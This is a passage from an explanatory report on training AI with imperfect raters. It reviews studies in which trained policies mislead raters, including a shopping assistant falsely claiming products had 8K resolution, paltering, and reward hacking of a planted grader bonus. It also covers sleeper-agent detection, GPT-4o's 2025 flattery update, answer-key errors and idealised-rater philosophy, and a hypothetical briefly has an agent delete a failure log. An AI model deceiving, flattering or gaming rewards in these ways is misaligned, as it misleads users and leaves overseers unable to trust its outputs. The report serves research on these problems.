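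Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared. On the model trained with the two easiest tests, the method did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore miss misbehaviour that arises from an imperfect reward.

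### Faults in the reading experiment

Later work has cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code. They found that the policy received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, it answered no for 86 to 88% of them. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all.

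A policy that cannot find the answer can earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat, as before. But the trained policies each gave a single letter, either A or B, on about 98% of the questions.

They then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they gave the newer model the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also depend on the older model or its prompts.

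Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the missing information as part of the design, because hurried raters cannot check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy should answer questions about a passage it has mostly not read. A developer who noticed this in a real system would fix it. The human judgments of the finished outputs are still valid measurements, but of a model that had little chance of learning the right answers.

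The critique also has gaps, because its researchers retrained the model in only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test whether fixing these smaller faults would change the result. They accept that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead those people, and that this has happened in products that learned from users' ratings, GPT-4o being the best-known example. But they doubt that the experiment measures how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid raters.

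### Shopping assistants and indifference to truth

A policy may also mislead raters about facts it has access to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant can see a table of eight features for every product. The customer wants a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but has to rely on the assistant to find out which products have it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated its satisfaction with the assistant.

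The researchers calculated the true value each customer got. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the wanted feature was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $800 when $600 would have been enough got 0.75. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

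The same researchers examined these assistants more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers prepared three versions of 1,200 scenarios, in which a table showed that the cheapest product had the wanted feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. They counted how often the assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

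| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the assistant had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them, the researchers asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the feature. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief p, and coded what it had told the customer as y, which was 1 for true and 0 for false. Their "Bullshit Index" is

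BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest assistant's claims follow its beliefs, so r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar also scores close to 0, because r is close to −1 and its claims still depend on its beliefs. An assistant that makes the same claims whatever it believes scores close to 1. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the researchers conclude that the assistant mostly still had the facts and had stopped being committed to reporting them. The belief measure is only another answer from the same model, however, so it may not capture everything the model represents.

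Training also made misleading but literally true statements, known as paltering, more frequent and more damaging. Before training, a reply that contained paltering lowered the customer's result by 0.49 on average, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, it lowered the result by 0.89, more than unsupported claims did. Collman pointed out that standards penalising only falsehoods leave this loophole.

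The shop is a very favourable setting for deception because the reward depended only on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the customer could not check the assistant's claims. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, training increased each form of misleading language by less than 10%. Another limitation is that a language model did the classifying, and people asked to spot the same forms hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). The claims about product features don't have this weakness, since the researchers could compare them with the table.

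*RLHS* also tested a remedy, which was to have raters judge the assistant only after seeing what happened after the purchase, as simulated by a language model. The simulation could be wrong, but the assistant's words didn't influence its errors, so the assistant gained nothing by raising false hopes. With delayed ratings, true value rose during training along with satisfaction, and the assistant in the television example admitted that none of the products had 8K resolution. An online study with real users also found that the method improved both their results and their satisfaction. The method only works when the outcome of following the advice becomes clear and a model can simulate it.

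### Planted errors in a rubric grader

Language models that score answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, have biases too, such as giving higher scores to long or flattering answers. It is hard to study how a policy exploits these biases because several act at once and the true quality of an open-ended answer is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting an error of their own. Their reward was

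reward = grader's score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing and praise of the answer itself. The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, which made eight training runs with a policy of four billion parameters.

In six of the eight runs, the policy found and exploited the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the grader's own score stalled or fell. In the other two runs, the policy rarely produced the feature by chance, and the researchers think it would have needed longer to discover the bonus.

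The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, and it tended to begin earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with successful answers early in training. The odds ratio for this association is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones. The two runs with odds ratios slightly above 1 began exploiting the bonus at steps 68 and 116, while the two with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, began at steps 478 and 460. If the same holds for human raters, a policy will first learn biases towards features that good answers often have anyway, such as fluency.

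A policy trained without the planted error improved from 31.7 to 33.3 on a test of instruction following, while those that exploited an error fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On health questions, training without the error raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The three exploiting policies scored 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4, so two of them still improved, but by less than the policy trained without the error. A policy can exploit its grader while getting better at the task, so a rising accuracy score does not prove that a reward is free of exploitable errors.

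The ground truth is weaker here than in the other experiments because the researchers measured quality during training with the same grader, without the bonus. The bonus was also large, given that they counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The runs show clearly how exploitation starts and spreads, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary graders make errors large enough to cause it.

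### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The policies in these experiments learned to exploit their graders, but a model can also learn to do better than the labels it is trained on. In 2023, a team at OpenAI tested this by using a weak model in place of the fallible rater, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed three steps:

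1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

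If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it had not simply copied its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents the relevant concept, such as whether a review is positive, and that the labels only have to indicate which concept is wanted.

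They also found a way to help the student resist wrong labels. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that rewards it for trusting its own best guess:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own best guess).

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target. Suppose the student classifies a statement as true, the weak supervisor gives it a 10% chance of being true, and α is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student's probability towards 0.10. With the extra term, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so the student still classifies the statement as true. On the language tasks, this raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. The term also makes the student's own mistakes harder to correct, so it helps only when the student is usually right where it disagrees with the supervisor.

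Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to the subject of this report. Students trained on a weak model's labels to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer recovered little of the performance gap, and no method worked well in every setting. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further improvements would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

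Researchers still use the same three steps and the same measure, for instance in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing, so the paper warns against training the student for too long. The supervisor is the other main limit. It needs to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right.

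### Consistency instead of labels

If a strong model already knows the answers, it might not need a supervisor's labels at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method called internal coherence maximisation, which trains a model on its own answers after making them as consistent with one another as possible. The large-scale version works as follows:

1. The pretrained model answers every question in an unlabelled dataset.
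2. A rule removes contradictions. If the model has marked two different results for the same sum as correct, for example, the rule keeps the more probable combination of labels.
3. The dataset is split into parts, with questions that constrain one another kept together. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other parts and then relabels that part.
4. The rule removes any new contradictions, the model trains on the updated labels, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

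The process keeps a label if the other labels make it predictable. Careless mistakes usually aren't predictable from the other labels, so the process tends to correct them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have performed as well as training on correct answers, and so has debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides.

The same paper explains the success in terms of coherence, the probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. When a developer has only a few reliable labels, many rules fit them equally well, and coherence breaks the tie in favour of the rule that is simplest to describe using the pretrained model. The paper proves that the pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of the starting points available in practice. It also notes that the full procedure is semi-supervised once the rest of the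 training pipeline is included.

The tie-breaker favours the truth only if the truth is the simplest pattern for the pretrained model. The answers an ordinary, mistaken person would give can also be highly consistent, and the model's training text is full of them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges that its method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the pretrained model. Consistency cannot recover a developer's own policy on borderline cases, for example, if the model has never come across it. The paper also reports that the basic version of the method, which places many labelled examples in the model's context at once, does not work with long inputs.

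### Tasks with known answers

The researchers knew the answer to every task in these experiments, except those with rubric graders, where they treated a score as the answer. They made questions hard to check by withholding something they had themselves, such as time, the product table or a better supervisor. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence of what a model would do on questions that nobody can answer.

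Burns and colleagues give two reasons the inference could be too optimistic. Their students had learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, and knowledge beyond human ability might be harder to elicit than these human-level answers. The students also had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes, whereas a more capable model will probably know how people make them. The experiments may therefore have left out the human simulator.

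Some evidence suggests that the effects of training spread beyond the training task. The shopping assistants trained on immediate satisfaction also did worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness, hallucination and privacy, although this training used only shopping scenarios. These tests also have answer keys, so the results show transfer only from one kind of checkable question to another.

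Developers also need known answers to choose a method. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the confidence loss worked best on language tasks, and extra training on unlabelled text worked best for reward modelling. On chess puzzles, the best method was a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Burns and colleagues could compare the methods because they had the correct answers. They consulted these answers many times during development, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a final check. A developer training on questions whose answers cannot be checked has no ceiling model and cannot calculate the performance gap recovered, so they would have to choose a method based on results from other tasks.

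## What deployed systems and expert answer keys show

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own mistakes, and from ratings and answer keys that other people later rechecked. Nobody holds back the true answers to score these systems, as an experimenter can.

### Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking scheme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By October 2024, volunteers had written about 1.28 million notes and submitted 78.8 million ratings. Meta now uses a version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

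A simple average of the ratings would favour whichever political side had more raters. X's algorithm therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper whose authors include staff of the scheme, give the model at its core. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

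r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n).

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how generous this user is. The user's viewpoint is f(u) and the note's slant is f(n), so their product raises the predicted rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. i(n) is the note's score. The forum post *Community Notes by X* explains that ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. A note normally needs a score of 0.40 to appear under the post it annotates.

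Suppose 90 raters from side A and 10 from side B rate two notes. Let μ be 0.3, and let all raters be equally generous, with a viewpoint of +1 for side A and −1 for side B.

| | Side A's average | Side B's average | Average of all 100 | Slant f(n) | Score i(n) | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.25 | No |
| Second note | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

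For the first note, 0.3 + i(n) + f(n) must equal 1.0 and 0.3 + i(n) − f(n) must equal 0.1, so the score i(n) is 0.25. The real algorithm estimates viewpoints and scores together from the ratings, and it holds back the scores of notes with few ratings.

This removes one source of shared error, the tendency of people on the same side to make the same mistakes. It does nothing about a misconception that both sides hold, which raises i(n) just as a true statement would. It also hides some true notes. The first note, for example, could be an accurate correction of a claim that side B would like to believe. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A volunteer who reads the cited source therefore counts as much as one who doesn't.

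Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on subjects with good reference works. In a 2024 study in the journal JAMA, medical researchers checked a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and rated 97.5% of them entirely accurate. The tradeoff is that most proposed notes are never published. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined about 1.7 million proposed notes and found that more than 90% had never reached the public. Published notes also often come late. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the notes are slow, and criticism of the delays prompted X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025.

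Li and colleagues propose letting language models write notes alongside people, who would still do all the rating. They also propose training the models on those ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and the reward would be the expected i(n) calculated from those predictions. This would reward a policy much more for notes that both sides find convincing than for notes that please only one side, whether or not the notes are correct.

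Li and colleagues list this danger first among the risks. They warn that models may learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and that better models could assemble evidence for nearly any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. They also expect a drift towards bland notes that offend nobody, and more notes than volunteers can rate. Their remedies include debates between AI systems about a note's merits and a reward for trying new styles. The paper sets out a design and a research agenda but reports no training run.

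X put the first change into practice in July 2025, when it began a pilot that let outside developers submit notes written by AI systems. The notes have to pass the same human ratings. Even without training on the ratings, this favors notes that raters approve, because developers can see which notes pass and write more like them. If each of 20 versions of a misleading note had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. The real chances are not independent, since the same people rate similar notes. Li and colleagues suggest grouping near-identical notes before anyone rates them.

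### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Community Notes raters judge whether a note helps readers in general, while ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record whether one user liked one reply. In April 2025 OpenAI used those clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

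According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

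An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.3 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.58. At 40%, the honest reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66. The flattering reply scores higher whenever user feedback makes up more than a third of the total. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

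Panel raters follow instructions and judge replies to other people's prompts, and a developer can have several of them judge the same reply to measure their agreement. Users click only when they feel like it, often on replies about their own plans, work or family. Nobody else rates the same conversation, so there is no agreement to measure. But users know what they wanted and may have tried the advice. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up for praise of a business plan is much weaker evidence that the plan is good.

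Users also give this feedback too early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the delayed ratings that helped the simulated shopping assistants, though a user may never find out that a compliment was undeserved.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, since it asked the same kind of people whose clicks had helped to train the model, a problem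 Ziegler and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### Criteria that physicians agree on

In medicine, a developer can consult experts and keep only the points on which they agree. OpenAI did this for part of HealthBench, its May 2025 test of how well language models answer health questions. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, with criteria written by 262 physicians who had experience in 60 countries. A typical criterion describes something a good reply should include or avoid, and a language model checks whether a reply meets it.

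Most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation, so they depend largely on what one physician thought was important. A subset called HealthBench Consensus uses 34 criteria, which recur across 3,671 conversations. Several physicians classified the conversations, for instance by whether they described an emergency, and a criterion applies only to conversations that physicians agreed were of the relevant kind.

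The subset gives a steadier score, but it leaves out 1,329 conversations, or 27% of the total. Its 34 criteria are also general, so they omit details specific to one patient, such as a bad interaction between two medicines, that a physician may notice and write a criterion about. Wang and colleagues accepted a similar loss when they discarded feedback that only one rater had given. Here the loss is likely to fall on hard cases, because physicians presumably agree more readily that crushing chest pain is an emergency than that a mild and ambiguous symptom is.

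For the same reason, agreement within the subset is weak evidence of how often physicians agree in general, since OpenAI built the subset by leaving out disagreement. The three psychiatrists described earlier, who judged every reply, agreed poorly on all factors. A model rewarded only on agreed criteria would get no guidance on the questions that divide physicians.

According to the survey, average scores on the full benchmark doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was about a third lower. Models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

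### Errors in expert answer keys

In 2026, two of the best-known answer keys in mathematics and programming turned out to contain many errors. Answers in these fields are right or wrong whatever experts prefer, but people still have to write the keys.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, with support from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. People then went through the set, and the corrected version of 12 June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

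A breakdown on the reference site systems-analysis.ru gives the details:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Models' scores rose across the board after the FrontierMath correction, while their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch statements collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version had evidently marked some correct answers wrong, so even a model that solved every problem would have scored below 100%.

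SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, had a similar fault. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI hired experienced developers to screen the problems, with three of them checking each one, and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had therefore passed the screening with flawed tests.

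The audit looked at problems that models were failing, so it was suited to finding tests that were too strict. A test that is too lenient lets a wrong fix pass, so the problem looks solved and is less likely to be audited. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that lenient tests matter at least as much when they serve as a reward.

### Machine-checked proofs

Research mathematics has no answer key, since nobody knows the answer until someone proves it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 groups of related results. The model produced them in a run on about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians normally settle such claims by reading the proofs, which may take months or years for an important one.

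A proof assistant such as Lean can replace part of that reading. A mathematician or an AI system writes each step of a proof in Lean's programming language so that a computer can check it. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or how many people believe it. Quartz (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI had released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs. In the October release, only about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, about 215 results depended on human readers.

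OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

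At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals and the same 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Other mathematicians found some manuscripts unreadable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

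Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to judge whether it follows the argument it was translated from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation, so the Lean check did not show that the original argument was correct.

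They found the same kind of mismatch in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The announcement came with a paper and a Lean proof. In one step, the paper claims to bound the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker statement, and does so by a different argument. In another step, both the bound and the argument differ.

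Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case, the theorem is as secure as the Lean check makes it, but the paper people would read to learn why it holds still needs human referees.

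People also have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they care about. In late October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics and the subject of another million-dollar problem. A committee of physicists held back the 1,147-page proof and released it in stages in November. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap, which OpenAI's result does not. If the objection is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the Lean code is flawless. This is one critic's view, but a computer check of the proof cannot settle it because it concerns the wording of the problem.

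### Errors that nobody has looked for

These cases rarely isolate a cause. The GPT-4o update combined the thumbs signal with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require training separate versions of the model, each leaving out one change. Community Notes has the same problem, since the accuracy of the displayed notes could come from the scoring algorithm, the volunteers who choose to write, or the subjects they choose.

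Counts of known errors also depend on how hard people looked. Three of 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%. If readers examined a tenth of the manuscripts closely enough to have an even chance of catching a fatal error, three discoveries would suggest about 60 faulty manuscripts. If they examined half and would catch nine errors in ten, three discoveries would suggest about seven. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

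The errors people find are also unlikely to be typical. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious in ordinary conversation, and Epoch could recheck its problems because it had a finite list of them and mathematicians to consult. If a chatbot gives a wrong but plausible date and the user never looks it up, no one records the error.

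## Defining the target as what ideal raters would agree on

Several proposals for training AI systems define the right answer as the one raters would agree on if they had enough time, information and help. An imagined rater with these advantages is called an idealised rater. Under this definition, a wrong date in a chatbot's answer is wrong even if nobody looks it up, because people would reject it if they did. Philosophers have long debated the same idea as a theory of truth, and their objections are relevant to the AI proposals too.

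### Truth as ideal agreement

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that the truth is the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. A century later, Hilary Putnam described truth in *Reason, Truth and History* as ideal rational acceptability, meaning that a statement is true if rational people would accept it under ideal conditions for judging it. Many commentators mistook this for Peirce's view, as Wright (2000) notes in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*. Peirce's definition depends on the final result of all inquiry, whereas Putnam's ideal conditions can differ from one statement to the next. Good light and a close look might be ideal for judging the colour of a chair, but not for judging a proof.

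Either definition has to say how ideal the judges are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) describes two extremes to avoid. If the judges know everything, the definition says only that the truth is what somebody who knows the truth would say. If they know only what people actually know, there are no truths left to discover. A position in between is hard to find, as the example of the Roman shopkeeper's breakfast shows. Judges can't determine what he ate from the surviving evidence, but if we suppose they were in the room, we have given them the answer.

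### Fitch's argument

Theories of this kind usually imply that every truth could be known. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that this apparently modest claim leads to an absurd one. Another logician, Alonzo Church, had sent him the argument in 1945 as an anonymous referee.

Suppose an AI agent's software installation failed, and the agent deleted the log before anyone read it, so that nobody ever finds out. The argument then runs as follows:

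1. The statement "the installation failed, and nobody ever knows that it failed" is true.
2. If every truth can be known, somebody could know this statement.
3. That person would know both halves of it, and would therefore know that the installation failed.
4. The second half must also be true, since people can know only what is true. So nobody ever knows that the installation failed.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody could know the statement, which contradicts step 2.

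Anyone who claims that every truth can be known must therefore accept that each truth is known by somebody at some time, including how many hairs the shopkeeper had on his head that morning.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington's reply suits idealised raters best. She distinguishes the situation a person is in from the situation their knowledge is about. People can know that having a tooth pulled would hurt without having it pulled. Likewise, somebody in a possible situation where the log survived could know that, in the real situation, the installation failed and nobody ever found out. This is not a contradiction, because the knower is not in the real situation. An idealised rater is such a person, judging real events from an imagined position.

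Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, questions how a person in an imagined situation could have thoughts about ours in particular. If that person thinks "the installation actually failed", the word "actually" refers to their own situation. A developer could partly answer this objection by specifying that the idealised rater receives a description of the real case, but then the verdict depends on how complete the description is.

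Neil Tennant instead claims that people could know any truth as long as knowing it involves no contradiction. This excludes the statement in step 1 but not ordinary statements. Critics call the restriction ad hoc. Tennant answers that the interesting dispute was always about whether some ordinary facts, such as facts about the distant past, might be forever unknowable, and that Fitch's argument doesn't affect that dispute. Williamson then tried to rebuild the paradox from statements that meet Tennant's condition, and Tennant replied that not all of them do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether and where Fitch's argument goes wrong.

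### The conditional fallacy

Fitch did not regard his result as a paradox. He was defining value, and his definition said roughly that a thing is valuable to a person if there is some truth that would make them want it if they knew that truth. If the truth is one that nobody can know, the second condition can never be met, and the definition becomes trivial. He therefore limited the definition to truths that people can know.

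He worried about a kind of conditional fallacy, which is to define a fact by what would happen under certain conditions when creating those conditions could change the fact. For example, a developer might define whether an explanation confuses beginners by what beginners would say if they had unlimited time and information. People with those advantages are no longer beginners, so they would find almost every explanation clear.

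The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used a stricter version of this objection in 1982 against the view that truth is ideal belief. In *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, Brogaard and Salerno (2005) describe this view as the claim that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if ideally rational judges would believe it in ideal circumstances. A simplified form of the objection starts by supposing that circumstances are not ideal. The statement "circumstances are not ideal" is then true, so by this definition judges in ideal circumstances would believe it. But whatever they believe in ideal circumstances is also true. Circumstances would then be both ideal and not ideal, so the supposition must be false, and circumstances must always be ideal. Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a theory of truth is to believe in God, though most other people would reject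 the theory instead.

Edgington's distinction also helps here. If the judges assess the real situation instead of their own, well-informed people can say that an explanation will confuse beginners, and judges in ideal circumstances can say that ours are not ideal. It is less clear whether this saves the strict philosophical definition. Brogaard and Salerno argue that definitions of this form commit some version of the fallacy unless we radically change our logic. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* defends the opposite view, that such arguments work only if one accepts controversial metaphysical assumptions. Wright thinks an amended definition can tie truth to evidence, meet Plantinga's objection and still allow for truths that people cannot recognise.

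A developer can leave this dispute open, because a training target may give odd results for statements about the judges themselves and still be useful for proofs, programs and dates. But the developer does need to describe the ideal conditions precisely enough to determine what the raters would do in them.

### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name refers to itself, as the procedure does.

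A version with a limited number of levels is easier to follow:

HCH₀(Q) = Hugh's answer to question Q on his own

HCHₙ(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCHₙ₋₁

HCH itself has no limit on n. It also depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy may think. No time passes for a copy while he waits for answers.

Say somebody asks Hugh whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and he can't see the answer immediately.

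1. Hugh realises that the answer is yes if n³ − n is always divisible by both 2 and 3. He puts these two questions to the machine.
2. The copy who receives the question about 2 asks whether n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and whether one of any two consecutive numbers is even.
3. The copy who receives the question about 3 asks about the same factorisation, and whether one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3.
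4. The four copies at the bottom can answer these questions by themselves, and all answer yes.
5. The two copies above them combine the answers and report that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and by 3. Hugh answers yes.

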